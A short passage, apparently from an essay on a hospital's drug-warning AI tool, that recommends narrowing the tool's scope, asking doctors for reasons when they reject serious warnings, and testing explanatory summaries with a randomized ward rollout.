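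It should also keep the tool's job narrow. The tool should warn about abortion drugs the same way it warns about other drugs, and decline to discuss abortion law. If the hospital also pays for the company's chatbot, it could put the tool and the chatbot in separate programs, though doctors who know that one company makes both may still connect them.

Forcing doctors to accept every warning would prevent the 14 missed warnings but also make them act on every wrong one. Asking them for a short reason when they reject a serious warning seems better. The reasons could show whether a doctor had a clinical objection or didn't trust the tool.

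The hospital could test this plan by introducing the summaries in half its wards, chosen at random, a few months before the others. If doctors in those wards reject fewer correct warnings but still reject the wrong ones, the summaries have improved their judgment. If they also accept more wrong warnings, the summaries have only made them more trusting.
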